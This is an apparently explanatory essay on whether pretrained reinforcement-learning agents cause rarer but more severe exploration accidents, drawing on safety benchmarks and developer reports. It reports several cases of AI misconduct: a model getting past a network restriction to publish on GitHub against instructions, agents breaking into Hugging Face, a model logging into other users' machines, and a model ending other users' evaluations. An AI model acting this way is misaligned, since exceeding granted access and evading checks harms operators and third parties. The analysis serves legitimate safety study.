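# Whether capable pretrained agents make exploration accidents rarer but more consequential

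## Exploration accidents and what pretraining changes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually comes to favor the actions that score well. To learn this way, an agent must sometimes try actions whose results are unknown, and some of those actions do harm. An exploration accident is unintended harm from an action that an agent tried in order to find out what works.

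The agents in the early literature on this problem began training with no knowledge of their task, and their first trials were close to random. Many current agents start from a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned to predict large amounts of human writing and code. These agents make fewer senseless moves, but they also tend to work in places where mistakes matter, such as shared servers, company databases and physical machines. Whether accidents become a smaller or larger problem depends on both how much rarer and how much worse they get.

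### How an agent learns by trial

An agent might be trained to repair a faulty program through a command line, a text window for typing instructions to a computer. Its policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Given the text on the screen, the policy might put most of its probability on running the program's tests, some on listing the files, and very little on deleting a folder. The agent draws one action from these probabilities, the computer responds, and the policy produces new probabilities for the new situation. A rollout is one complete attempt, from first action to last. At the end, a checking program assigns the reward, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then adjusts the network to make the actions in well-rewarded rollouts more probable and those in poorly rewarded rollouts less probable. Over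 many rollouts, the policy moves toward a higher expected total reward.

The reward carries information only about actions the agent has taken. If the agent finds a repair that passes the tests half the time and keeps repeating it, it will never find one that passes every time. So it has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that seem less than ideal given current information but help the agent learn about its environment.

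Older algorithms explored crudely. Under epsilon-greedy, an agent usually takes the best action it has found so far, but with some small probability it picks one at random. Under R-max, the agent favors untried actions because it assumes they will turn out well. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither method steers the agent away from danger.

### The problem as posed in 2016 and measured in 2019

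*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists safe exploration as one of five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. The paper attributes the danger of exploration to the learning process rather than to a badly written objective. An agent with exactly the right reward may still do something irrecoverable because it has not yet learned what its actions do. The paper treats reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way the designers did not intend, as a separate problem.

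*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses the example of an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A bad trial in a video game at worst lowers the score, but a robot helicopter may crash, and an agent may enter a state it cannot leave. Engineers can often handle these risks by programming a fixed response, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

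Two remarks in the 2016 paper bear directly on pretrained agents. The first is that prior knowledge can make exploration safer. A person who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little knowledge to see that the book is safer. Amodei and colleagues accordingly suggested using human demonstrations to build a baseline policy and then limiting how far the agent explores away from it. (The KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes divergence from a reference policy, applies much the same idea to language models.) The second remark, however, is that exploration that follows a consistent plan over a long period could do more harm, since a coherent bad policy "may be more insidious than mere random actions." A robot with a plan can carry the mop all the way to the outlet, which a robot moving at random will seldom do. The paper offered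 no experiment to test this conjecture.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, framed the problem as building agents that respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided simulated environments for measuring this, in which a robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. To explain the need for it, the announcement gave the example of a factory robot arm that flails randomly at the start of training, because it has not yet learned anything, and could hit someone nearby.

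The main design decision was to measure harm separately from reward, so each environment gives a reward for the task and a cost for unsafe contact, such as touching a fragile vase or entering a marked hazard. In this setup, called constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a set limit. OpenAI explained how this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance, and if trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

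The accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommended measuring the final policy's reward, the final policy's cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. Only the last measure, the cost rate, captures exploration, because it includes what the agent did while it was still learning. In tests on 18 environments, two algorithms that automatically adjust the penalty for incurring cost had roughly a quarter of the cost rate of an unconstrained algorithm and between a quarter and a third of its reward.

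In this setting, "safe" meant a total cost of no more than 25 per 1,000-step episode, with each unsafe step adding 1. For the simpler robots, a training run lasted 10 million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at the limit would still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Because every unsafe step added the same cost, the benchmark measured how often harm occurred but not how severe it was. That simplification was reasonable for simulated vases, but it poorly suits agents whose errors range from a mistyped file name to a deleted database.

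Researchers still study the problem under the same name and with some of the same tools. *Safety Gymnasium*, a later suite, offers a library of 16 algorithms, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) cites *Concrete Problems*.

### From random keystrokes to plausible commands

A base model is a model trained only to predict its data, before any training on instructions or rewards. When the data and the actions are both text, the base model is already a policy of sorts, because a network that gives probabilities to the next words on a screen also gives probabilities to the next command. Developers usually fine-tune the base model on examples of the desired behavior before they begin reinforcement learning. The result is the starting policy. The prior is the set of probabilities that this policy gives to different behaviors before any reward is applied.

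The command line illustrates how much the pretrained prior changes exploration. Suppose an agent without that prior types at random, with 95 printable characters and the Enter key all equally likely. The chance that its next three keystrokes are "ls" and Enter, which lists the files in a folder on many systems, is about 1 in 885,000. Deleting a folder called "data" with "rm -r data" and Enter takes eleven correct keystrokes, which have a chance of about 1 in 6 × 10²¹. Random typing will occasionally produce a short valid command, but it mostly produces error messages, so the agent's incompetence protects the computer.

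Text adventure games, where a player types commands such as "open door", pose the same difficulty. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) noted that *Zork I* recognizes 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands. Very few of these do anything in a given situation, and random sampling produced commands like "eat troll with egg". They further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on transcripts of people playing other games and had it propose 30 commands at each step. A reinforcement learning agent then chose one. In one scene the proposals included "move rug", which uncovers a trap door.

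Pretraining helped, but it was not enough alone. Without training on the transcripts, GPT-2 failed to produce commands that the games could parse. A network of the same design trained only on the transcripts led to an average score of 6.8% of the maximum, compared with 9.4% for the pretrained one. Yao and colleagues also suspected that their model sped up exploration by leaving out commands that work but that no human would issue, such as "throw egg at sword".

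If that is right, the filter passes only what people commonly do. This does no harm in a game. On a real computer, it removes many pointless actions, some of them harmful, but keeps powerful ones such as deleting folders, changing permissions and restarting services, because system administrators do these things every day. A model that has learned from their records should give such commands non-negligible probability wherever the context seems to call for them.

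By 2026 invalid commands had almost disappeared, at least in one test. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work through a command line, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a single fixed configuration on four benchmarks and checked the records for failures such as bad syntax, unknown commands and malformed arguments. The rate rounded to 0.0% on all four. Their rules were narrow, and the survey says that broader mistakes appear in commands that are well formed but wrong for the state of the machine. An indicator for these state errors ranged from 7.7% to 23.3% across the benchmarks. Another indicator, for actions that raise governance questions (permissions, credentials, deletion and network access), ranged from 0.5% to 4.5%. Such actions are not necessarily accidents, but the figures are consistent with an agent that nearly always issues well-formed commands and sometimes issues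 consequential ones.

### Exploration during training and within a single attempt

A pretrained agent explores on two timescales. Training-time exploration means trying varied actions during reinforcement learning, which makes the rewarded ones more likely later. Epsilon-greedy performs this kind of exploration, and Safety Gym measured it. In-context exploration means trying one approach after another within a single rollout, without changing the model's weights. For example, the agent reads an error message and tries something else.

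Bin and colleagues describe a case of failed in-context exploration. An agent had to install a software package and repeatedly tried to build it and the components it needed. Error codes were returned by 38.5% of its commands for setting up the environment. The attempt ended before the agent had checked whether the package would load, and the package did not load. By contrast, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports better recovery by Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the business platform ServiceNow. Its error rates were similar in completed and failed tasks, so it generally recovered when an individual call went wrong. A few of the failed tasks ran past 30 calls, apparently in unproductive loops. On a live system, each retry could make an unwanted change.

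If a harmful trial during training earns reward, training makes that action more probable in later rollouts. A harmful trial in context does not itself change the network's weights, but it can occur wherever the agent is working, including in a customer's systems long after training has ended. Safety Gym's cost rate would miss these later accidents because it covers only training. The two kinds of trial also overlap, since one training rollout may contain dozens of in-context trials, and the reward at the end affects how readily the agent will try things in future.

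### Counting the harm

The question of whether accidents become rarer but more consequential needs an account with three terms:

**expected harm = number of actions × accident rate × average severity**

The accident rate is the probability that a single action causes an accident, and the average severity is the mean harm per accident, in any chosen unit. The following figures are hypothetical.

| | Actions | Accident rate | Accidents | Average severity | Expected harm |
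|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starting from nothing | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Pretrained agent | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The pretrained agent's accident rate is 10,000 times lower and it has a tenth as many accidents, yet it does 100 times as much harm because its accidents are more severe and it acts 1,000 times as often. Severity alone would not make its total higher, since its expected harm per action is lower, at 0.001 units against 0.01. With only a million actions, it would be expected to have one accident and do 1,000 units of harm, a tenth of the other agent's total. Anyone who argues that pretraining makes matters worse therefore has to say whether they mean the severity of each accident, the amount of use, or both.

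"Rarer" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean fewer accidents per action or fewer in total. In the table, the pretrained agent's accidents are rarer in both senses. If it took 100 billion actions at the same accident rate, it would have 100,000 accidents, ten times as many as the agent that started from nothing, though each action would still be 10,000 times less likely to cause one. Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate to the total cost. A rate allows a fair comparison between runs of different lengths, but they conceded that a very long run could "average away" harm done early on.

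Accident rates per action are comparable only if the actions are of similar size. The random typist's action is a keystroke, while a pretrained agent's may be a whole script that alters thousands of files. When the sizes differ, it is safer to compare totals.

Average severity can also mislead. A thousand accidents with an average severity of 1,000 might all be about that severe, or 999 might have a severity of 1 and the last a severity of 999,001. The expected harm is the same, but in the second case, a developer could see hundreds of accidents and conclude that all accidents are minor. Even accidents of the first kind are hard to detect when they are rare. If accidents are independent and occur at a rate of one per million actions, a test of a million actions has about a 37% chance of including none.

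## The view that pretraining makes exploration accidents minor

On one view, pretraining solves most of the exploration problem. A pretrained agent can already recognize destructive actions, so it doesn't need to try them to learn that they are destructive. It succeeds early, so it needs fewer trials. It trains on copies of files and services in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside, so most failed trials waste only computing time. Training also keeps the agent close to a policy that already produces acceptable behavior.

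Few people have set out all four steps together. The view is mostly implicit in how developers train agents, and its parts appear separately, often in arguments that aren't about safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes a "new era" in which developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that requirement was new in 2026, developers probably relied in earlier runs on an argument they had not written down in this form.

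*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* is more explicitly optimistic, but about a related question. It argues that the rise of agents built around language models should cut a person's credence in a misalignment catastrophe, given the development of human-level AI, by a factor of about ten. Someone could accept this argument, which is not about exploration, and still expect many accidents from trial and error.

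The four steps are most persuasive together, because their effects multiply and none of them has to be perfect. Suppose an agent that starts from nothing needs a million rollouts to learn a task, and one in 100 includes a destructive action, for a total of 10,000 destructive rollouts. Suppose a pretrained agent needs 10,000 rollouts, and one in 10,000 is destructive, for an expected total of one. If the sandbox contains 99% of destructive actions, the pretrained agent would cause an expected 0.01 accidents outside it per task, or one accident per 100 tasks. The agent that started from nothing would cause an expected 100 accidents on one task. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a defender of the view can admit that agents sometimes make destructive mistakes and that sandboxes sometimes fail to contain them.

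### Knowing what is destructive

An agent with no prior knowledge can learn that deleting a database is a mistake only by deleting one and receiving a low reward. A pretrained model has already learned from manuals, warnings and accounts by people who lost their data. If that knowledge shapes its policy, the model will give deletion a low probability unless the task calls for it, without having to try it first.

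Much of the step's appeal comes from the comparison with human learners. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, observed in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. The best automated driving systems of the time needed millions of reinforcement learning trials in virtual environments, and still drove less reliably than people.

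LeCun's comparison supports the value of prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that text supplies the right kind. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he thinks an AI system must build its picture of reality through its "senses", for instance by watching videos of how objects behave. Learning from text is probably less of a limitation for an agent at a command line, where people have described most of the dangers in writing, than for a robot handling a glass.

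This step holds only if the agent's knowledge covers the situation it is in. Whether deleting a folder called "data" is routine or disastrous may depend on whether anyone has backed it up. The agent can't learn that from pretraining, so it has to check or ask.

The agent also has to act on this knowledge. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that language model agents often answer correctly when asked whether a command that deletes everything on a machine is dangerous, but are likely to miss the same risk during a task and may even run such a command themselves. If this is common among the agents that developers now train, a model's answers to safety questions are weak evidence of how it will explore.

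A milder case comes from OpenAI, which tested a new monitoring system by replaying situations in which an internal model had previously misbehaved. In one of the incidents the monitor missed, the model found that a resource it had been using was gone. It started logging in to its user's other running machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI saw no good reason for this but judged the incident low in severity. A defender of the view can point to that judgment, but the model tried other people's machines even though it presumably had enough general knowledge to recognize that they were off limits.

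### Succeeding early

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy argued that pretraining should come first. In OpenAI's early years, he worked there on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, a project he now thinks came far too early. An agent that is "keyboard mashing" earns reward so seldom that it has almost nothing to learn from, however much computing power its developers use. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, and Karpathy says "you have to get the language model first."

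If each rollout succeeds independently with probability *p*, an agent fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before its first success. That is 999,999 failures when *p* is one in a million, and between two and three when *p* is 30%. Training needs many more rollouts than it takes to reach one success, but an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has successes to learn from almost immediately.

Karpathy was talking about wasted computing. Applying his point to safety requires the further assumption that each failed trial carries some risk and that this risk does not rise as the number of trials falls.

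In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) measured how much a language model can reduce the trials an agent needs. They used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks in which an agent may have up to 50 legal actions at a step. Their method resembles the one Yao and colleagues used for text adventures. A fixed language model with 7 billion parameters proposed five actions, and a second network, trained by reinforcement learning, chose among them. This version learned the tasks, while standard algorithms that searched the full set of actions struggled to begin learning.

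The language model relied on the second network to choose among its suggestions. Taking its first suggestion at every step gave a score of 0.19 on the training tasks, compared with 0.62 when the second network chose among five. The score rose to 0.77 with ten suggestions and fell to 0.65 with fifteen. Yan and colleagues suggest that a longer list is more likely to include the best action, but also brings in actions that the second network has not learned to evaluate. On unfamiliar tasks, the language model scored 0.04 alone and 0.38 with the second network choosing among five suggestions. So "succeeds early" is not quite the right description of this result, because the model made good shortlists but performed poorly when it chose actions alone.

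Their clearest figures come from a cooking game in which the agent has to deliver a salad. The algorithms learned only from recorded steps, without taking new actions. With about 1,000 steps, the algorithm that used a language model's shortlist scored 1.01, where delivering the dish is worth 1. The standard version scored 0.32 with either 1,000 or 12,000 steps. It had learned to chop the vegetables but didn't finish the dish until it had 24,000 steps. Yan and colleagues put the reduction in steps needed at 90% or more.

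That is a large reduction in data, but these were games with no real harm to measure, and fewer trials don't imply a lower accident rate per trial. Suppose one of 50 possible actions is destructive. An agent that picks at random will take it 2% of the time. If a language model always includes it in a shortlist of five because it looks relevant, an agent that picks at random from the list will take it 20% of the time. Even if the agent then needed only a tenth as many trials, the expected number of accidents would be the same. The shortlist makes exploration safer only if it leaves out destructive actions at least as reliably as pointless ones.

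The reduction in exploration may also not last, because a developer who needs a tenth as many rollouts per task may train on ten times as many tasks, or on longer ones. Pretraining may also help less on unusual work. Karpathy remarked in the same interview that agents are not very good at going beyond what exists on the internet. Evidence against this step would include a rise in total training actions from one generation of agents to the next, or tasks on which a pretrained agent fails as many times as a novice and does more damage each time.

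### Failing on copies

The argument depends more on the sandbox than on any other step. If an agent deletes a copy of a database inside a disposable machine, the developer discards the machine and starts another. The rollout has used some electricity and processor time, and perhaps taught the agent something.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this practice in detail. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind network barriers that cut off the whole cluster. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, and virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) isolate its work from the underlying hardware. OpenAI says it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because a model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits its developers' intentions, is less certain then. So the company endorses part of the view, but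 it trusts containment more than the agent's good behavior.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them or reach the internet.

This step does not depend on pretraining. A sandbox limits the harm from failure just as well for an agent that types at random, which would be easier to contain because it would seldom find a way out. Pretraining helps only if the agent's knowledge reduces its chance of testing the barriers by more than its skill increases its chance of getting through them.

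Three other things must be true. The sandbox must be isolated from real systems, because if someone leaves a working password or a connection to a live service inside it, an ordinary command can do real damage without any escape. All the trials must take place in the sandbox, which is not so when developers train on interactions with customers, or when a finished agent explores in context on a customer's systems. Finally, the agent must not learn habits that would do harm outside the sandbox. If deleting a folder and starting again is often the quickest route to a reward, and the sandbox always restores the folder afterward, training will favor deletion, and the agent may go on to delete folders that nothing restores.

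### Staying near an acceptable policy

Reinforcement learning could undo all this by teaching an agent to do things its starting policy almost never did. The last step of the argument is that it does not change the agent that much. This step starts from the claim that current models already behave well. The forum post *Is behavioral safety solved in non-adversarial conditions* suggests that two training methods seem sufficient to make language models "behaviorally safe" in ordinary use, by which it means that they avoid obviously bad acts such as lying, stealing and breaking the law. The methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, which has a model judge answers against written principles.

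The claim covers only typical users acting in good faith, not attempts to trick the model. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward, so even without any intent to trick the model, it can find behavior that no ordinary user would draw out. Good conduct with typical users is therefore weaker evidence about how the model will behave during training than it first appears.

How much protection the starting policy gives depends on how strongly training holds the agent to it. Yan and colleagues show that, as the number of proposals grows, their method of choosing actions approaches this rule:

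**new probability ∝ prior probability × exp(*Q*/α)**

Here *Q* is the estimated future reward of an action, and α sets the strength of the pull toward the prior. Maximizing estimated reward minus a KL penalty of strength α gives the same rule. An action to which the prior gives zero probability stays at zero, but the probability of a rare action depends heavily on α. Suppose the prior gives a destructive shortcut a one-in-a-million chance, the shortcut has a reward of 1, and every alternative has a reward of 0. The shortcut's probability rises to about 2% with α at 0.1, and above 99% with α at 0.05. This step holds only if the pull is strong enough to outweigh any reward a harmful action can bring. It fails if agents that start out acceptable learn harmful behavior during training, even when they stay close to the starting policy on average.

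*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* uses a physical robot to test what a prior can achieve under much stricter safeguards. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data and learns a model of its surroundings. Before each real action, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent took that action and then followed the cautious policy. If the total reaches a set limit, the agent switches to the cautious policy.

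The agent tries its riskier actions inside the learned model. Each simulated attempt ends where the cautious policy would have taken over, and receives only the reward that policy could expect from there. Training therefore favors routes that earn more reward without triggering a takeover.

The researchers tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. In all five repetitions, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout training, and it ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward. SOOPER also stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy had learned under slightly wrong physics. The competing algorithms started from the same cautious policy but did not stay within the limit on every task.

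That comparison counts against a simple reading of the step, because a safe starting point was not enough to keep training safe. SOOPER did better because it could hand control back to the cautious policy at any moment, whereas a KL penalty does not stop any particular action. SOOPER's mathematical guarantee assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the learned model estimates its own uncertainty correctly. As in Safety Gym, the limit applies to expected cost. In the simulated tasks, the researchers generally estimated that cost over batches of 128 attempts, which can hide a single bad crash.

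### When the steps fail together

Multiplying the four steps assumes that they fail independently, but they may not. The skill that lets an agent succeed early may also help it find a gap in its sandbox. If a destructive shortcut earns more reward, training both weakens the effect of the agent's knowledge and moves the agent away from its starting policy.

The hypothetical pretrained agent above had one destructive rollout in 10,000, and its sandbox contained 99% of such rollouts. That 99% no longer applies if destructive actions tend to be the ones that get past the sandbox. In the worst case, the expected number of real accidents per task rises a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, even though destructive rollouts are no more frequent and the sandbox still stops nearly every ordinary mistake.

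## The view that accidents become rarer but worse

The opposing view is that pretrained agents have fewer accidents but do more harm in each one. Anthropic came close to stating this view in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's abilities and risks. The company called the model its best-aligned yet, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic compared the model to experienced mountain guides, who may endanger clients more than careless beginners do because they are hired for harder, more remote climbs. The model seldom took reckless or destructive actions, but when it did, the consequences tended to be "more dramatic" than with weaker models.

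As applied to exploration, the argument has three premises:

1. Competence: a capable agent that meets an obstacle finds a way around it, where a weak agent fails harmlessly.
2. Reach: agents hold passwords, run code and work on shared infrastructure, so a single action can affect many systems.
3. Content: the prior includes harmful strategies that the model learned from human text.

The conclusion is that a pretrained agent's accidents do more harm, on average, than those of an agent that started from nothing.

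### Competence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provides the best illustration of the first premise. It describes an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. In an internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions were to open a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on the public site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. A restriction blocked outside access, but after an hour the model got past it and opened the pull request.

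OpenAI soon closed the request, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cited it. The harm was slight because the model had published only a training method. The same act could have done serious harm if the model had been working with customer records, and closing the request would not have undone that harm.

Earlier models had not managed this. OpenAI says that they generally stopped at such restrictions and returned to the user, but also that on this task they were less persistent, failed to find a weakness and gave up. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a model is not safe merely because it looked for a way out and didn't find one. If the earlier models were looking, greater competence exposed a tendency they already had. If they stopped without looking, the newer model differed in what it would attempt as well as in what it could do.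 Either way, the weaker models did no harm here and the stronger one did. But OpenAI gave no count of attempts, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often.

Part of the trouble may have been a lack of competence. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. Mowshowitz doubted that forgetting was the main problem, and another of OpenAI's incidents supports his view. The model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and an automated check blocked it. The model evidently hadn't forgotten the check, because it told the user that it was working around it.

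### Reach

An agent with broad permissions can do widespread damage without getting past any restriction. A researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model ended all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the long-horizon model found that its commands were hanging and issued another to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but this command timed out before it took effect.

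Irreversible actions make up a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on its models, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible. That category includes sending an email to a customer, so most of these actions were probably not dangerous. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions, and real actions couldn't always be distinguished from simulated ones. Still, the figures suggest that the second premise describes a minority of agent actions, and that average severity depends heavily on the outcomes of that minority.

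*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the new nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, calls physical embodiment a "risk amplifier" because a robot can act physically without first persuading a person to act for it. The paper sets aside the frequent failures of current robots, since companies will have to fix those to sell their products. It focuses on robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use, which is the same "rarer but worse" pattern.

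### Content

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, holds a strong version of the third premise. In November 2026, the Hindustan Times article *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reported his argument that developers are in effect producing "imitation humans." He said the people who wrote the training data wanted to stay alive, get rich and gain power, so systems that imitate them are likely to acquire the same objectives. He pointed to tests in which AI systems blackmailed an engineer who was about to switch them off.

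Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview system card, makes a narrower claim about harmful behavior that a model may learn in pretraining and that later training doesn't sufficiently suppress. Anthropic believes this is the root cause of blackmail by its own models. But it expects such behavior to be less severe than some other kinds of misalignment, because it sees no reason for the behavior to be strategic or consistent across situations. Its main concern is that a situation might bring out a rare harmful behavior and also happen to offer a good opportunity to do damage.

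This makes content the weakest of the three premises as a reason to expect worse accidents. Content mainly affects what an agent might try. When every ordinary approach has failed, a pretrained agent can still try other strategies, including some that an agent typing at random would almost never produce. The damage then depends on whether the strategy works and what the agent can reach. Human text also contains many warnings against those strategies.

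### Who holds which premises

Russell has asserted all three premises, though on different occasions and about AI in general rather than exploration. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said in February that the problem comes from "a combination of misalignment and competence" and called training on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe." In November, Hindustan Times reported his claim about reach, which was that "significant loss of control events" were already happening in cyberspace and could easily occur in financial markets.

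OpenAI's statement on the Hugging Face incident asserts the premises about competence and reach but does not blame human text. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, called the incident a "warning shot." It said the company's models were now powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic's two documents together cover all three premises. Anthropic also claims that harmful actions have become rarer, a claim missing from Russell's remarks and OpenAI's statement.

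### Whether the conclusion follows

The *Alignment Risk Update* divides the risk into the chance that a model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Its threat model excludes "honest mistakes," but the same division also applies to accidents. Content affects what an agent attempts, competence affects whether the attempt succeeds, and reach affects how much harm follows.

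Suppose a weak agent tries to get past a restriction in one rollout in 100 and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, so it gets through in one rollout in 100,000. A more capable agent that tries only a tenth as often but succeeds half the time gets through in one rollout in 2,000, which is 50 times as often. The second agent is more cautious, but its 500-fold higher success rate outweighs the tenfold drop in attempts.

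So the premises give good reason to expect some serious accidents that weak agents could not cause. Whether the average accident becomes more harmful also depends on which accidents disappear. In the hypothetical figures below, both agents take the same number of actions. A minor accident does 1 unit of harm and a severe one does 100.

| | Minor accidents | Severe accidents | Average harm per accident | Total harm |
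|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 990 | 10 | 1.99 | 1,990 |
| Capable agent | 10 | 5 | 34 | 510 |

The capable agent's average accident is about 17 times as harmful, but the agent has half as many severe accidents and does about a quarter of the total harm. The average rises because most of the minor accidents have gone. "Rarer but worse" can therefore describe an improvement. To show that pretraining has made agents more dangerous per action, a study would have to find that severe accidents have become more frequent per action, or so much more harmful that the added harm outweighs the fall in their number.

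Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview is some evidence for that stronger claim. Even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic considered them riskier because they were more capable and people used them for new purposes. The company observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. It didn't score them on a scale of harm, so its comparison of severity is a judgment. Anthropic then changed the training and saw no equally severe misbehavior from the final version, so the worst accidents may be limited to a stage of development that better training can shorten.

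### Better foresight

An agent that is good at finding solutions should also be good at predicting their side effects. If its foresight improves as fast as its skill, a capable agent should be especially good at avoiding severe accidents, because foreseeing one gives it the strongest reason to stop.

Anthropic's results partly support this view. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, lists failure rates on a test of destructive actions: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than the company's more capable recent models. However, in June 2026 Anthropic reported that the newer Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on alignment tests and still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively.

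These comparisons can't show how much of the decline in incidents came from the model's foresight and how much from training it to be careful. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times with these incidents in mind, so at least part of the improvement probably came from that work. A developer that trained only for capability might not see the same decline.

An agent may also foresee harm and go ahead anyway. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview during unwanted actions and often found signs that the model represented its actions as rule violations, even when its written reasoning didn't mention this. During the Hugging Face incident, some of OpenAI's agents declined to take part because they judged the attack unethical, while others noted that it was probably unauthorized and continued.

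### Reach as a human choice

People also decide how much access an agent has, since pretraining doesn't give it a password or permission to delete files. They could limit that access, require approval for irreversible actions, or watch the agent more closely. The security company Recorded Future argues along these lines in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. It was less troubled by the agents' ability to carry out an attack than by the operators' failure to monitor and prepare for one.

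Operators can evidently reduce how often a model attempts harm by changing its setup, even if its underlying abilities stay the same. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software.

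This is a strong objection to treating severe accidents as an inevitable result of pretraining, but it is weaker as a prediction, for two reasons. An agent that can get past restrictions can gain more access than anyone granted it, as the long-horizon model did. People also tend to grant more access to agents that have worked well for them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not stopped supervising it. But interrupting an agent after it has begun to act does little good when the action is quick and irreversible.

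If people respond to a low accident rate by giving an agent more reach, the low rate helps make the remaining accidents more severe. The mountain guide comparison illustrates this effect, which can happen even if the agent is as careful as before.

### Whether accidents become rarer

None of the three premises implies that accidents become less frequent. The competence premise is a reason to expect more accidents wherever a restriction used to stop weaker agents, because more capable agents will breach it in some cases where weaker ones failed harmlessly. The claim that accidents become rarer needs separate evidence, and much of that evidence comes from developers' own tests and monitoring.

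Anthropic monitored internal use and found that Mythos Preview and its earlier versions tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of their responses. But tests run before a model is used may miss the accidents that matter most. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated tests had difficulty imitating long sessions on network-connected computers, where the reckless behavior occurred, and so did not clearly show beforehand how severe it could be.

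A low accident rate per action also does not mean that the total number of accidents will fall. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026) quotes a researcher who expects unforeseen events like the Hugging Face incident to become "increasingly common."

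## The view that containment and rewards are at fault

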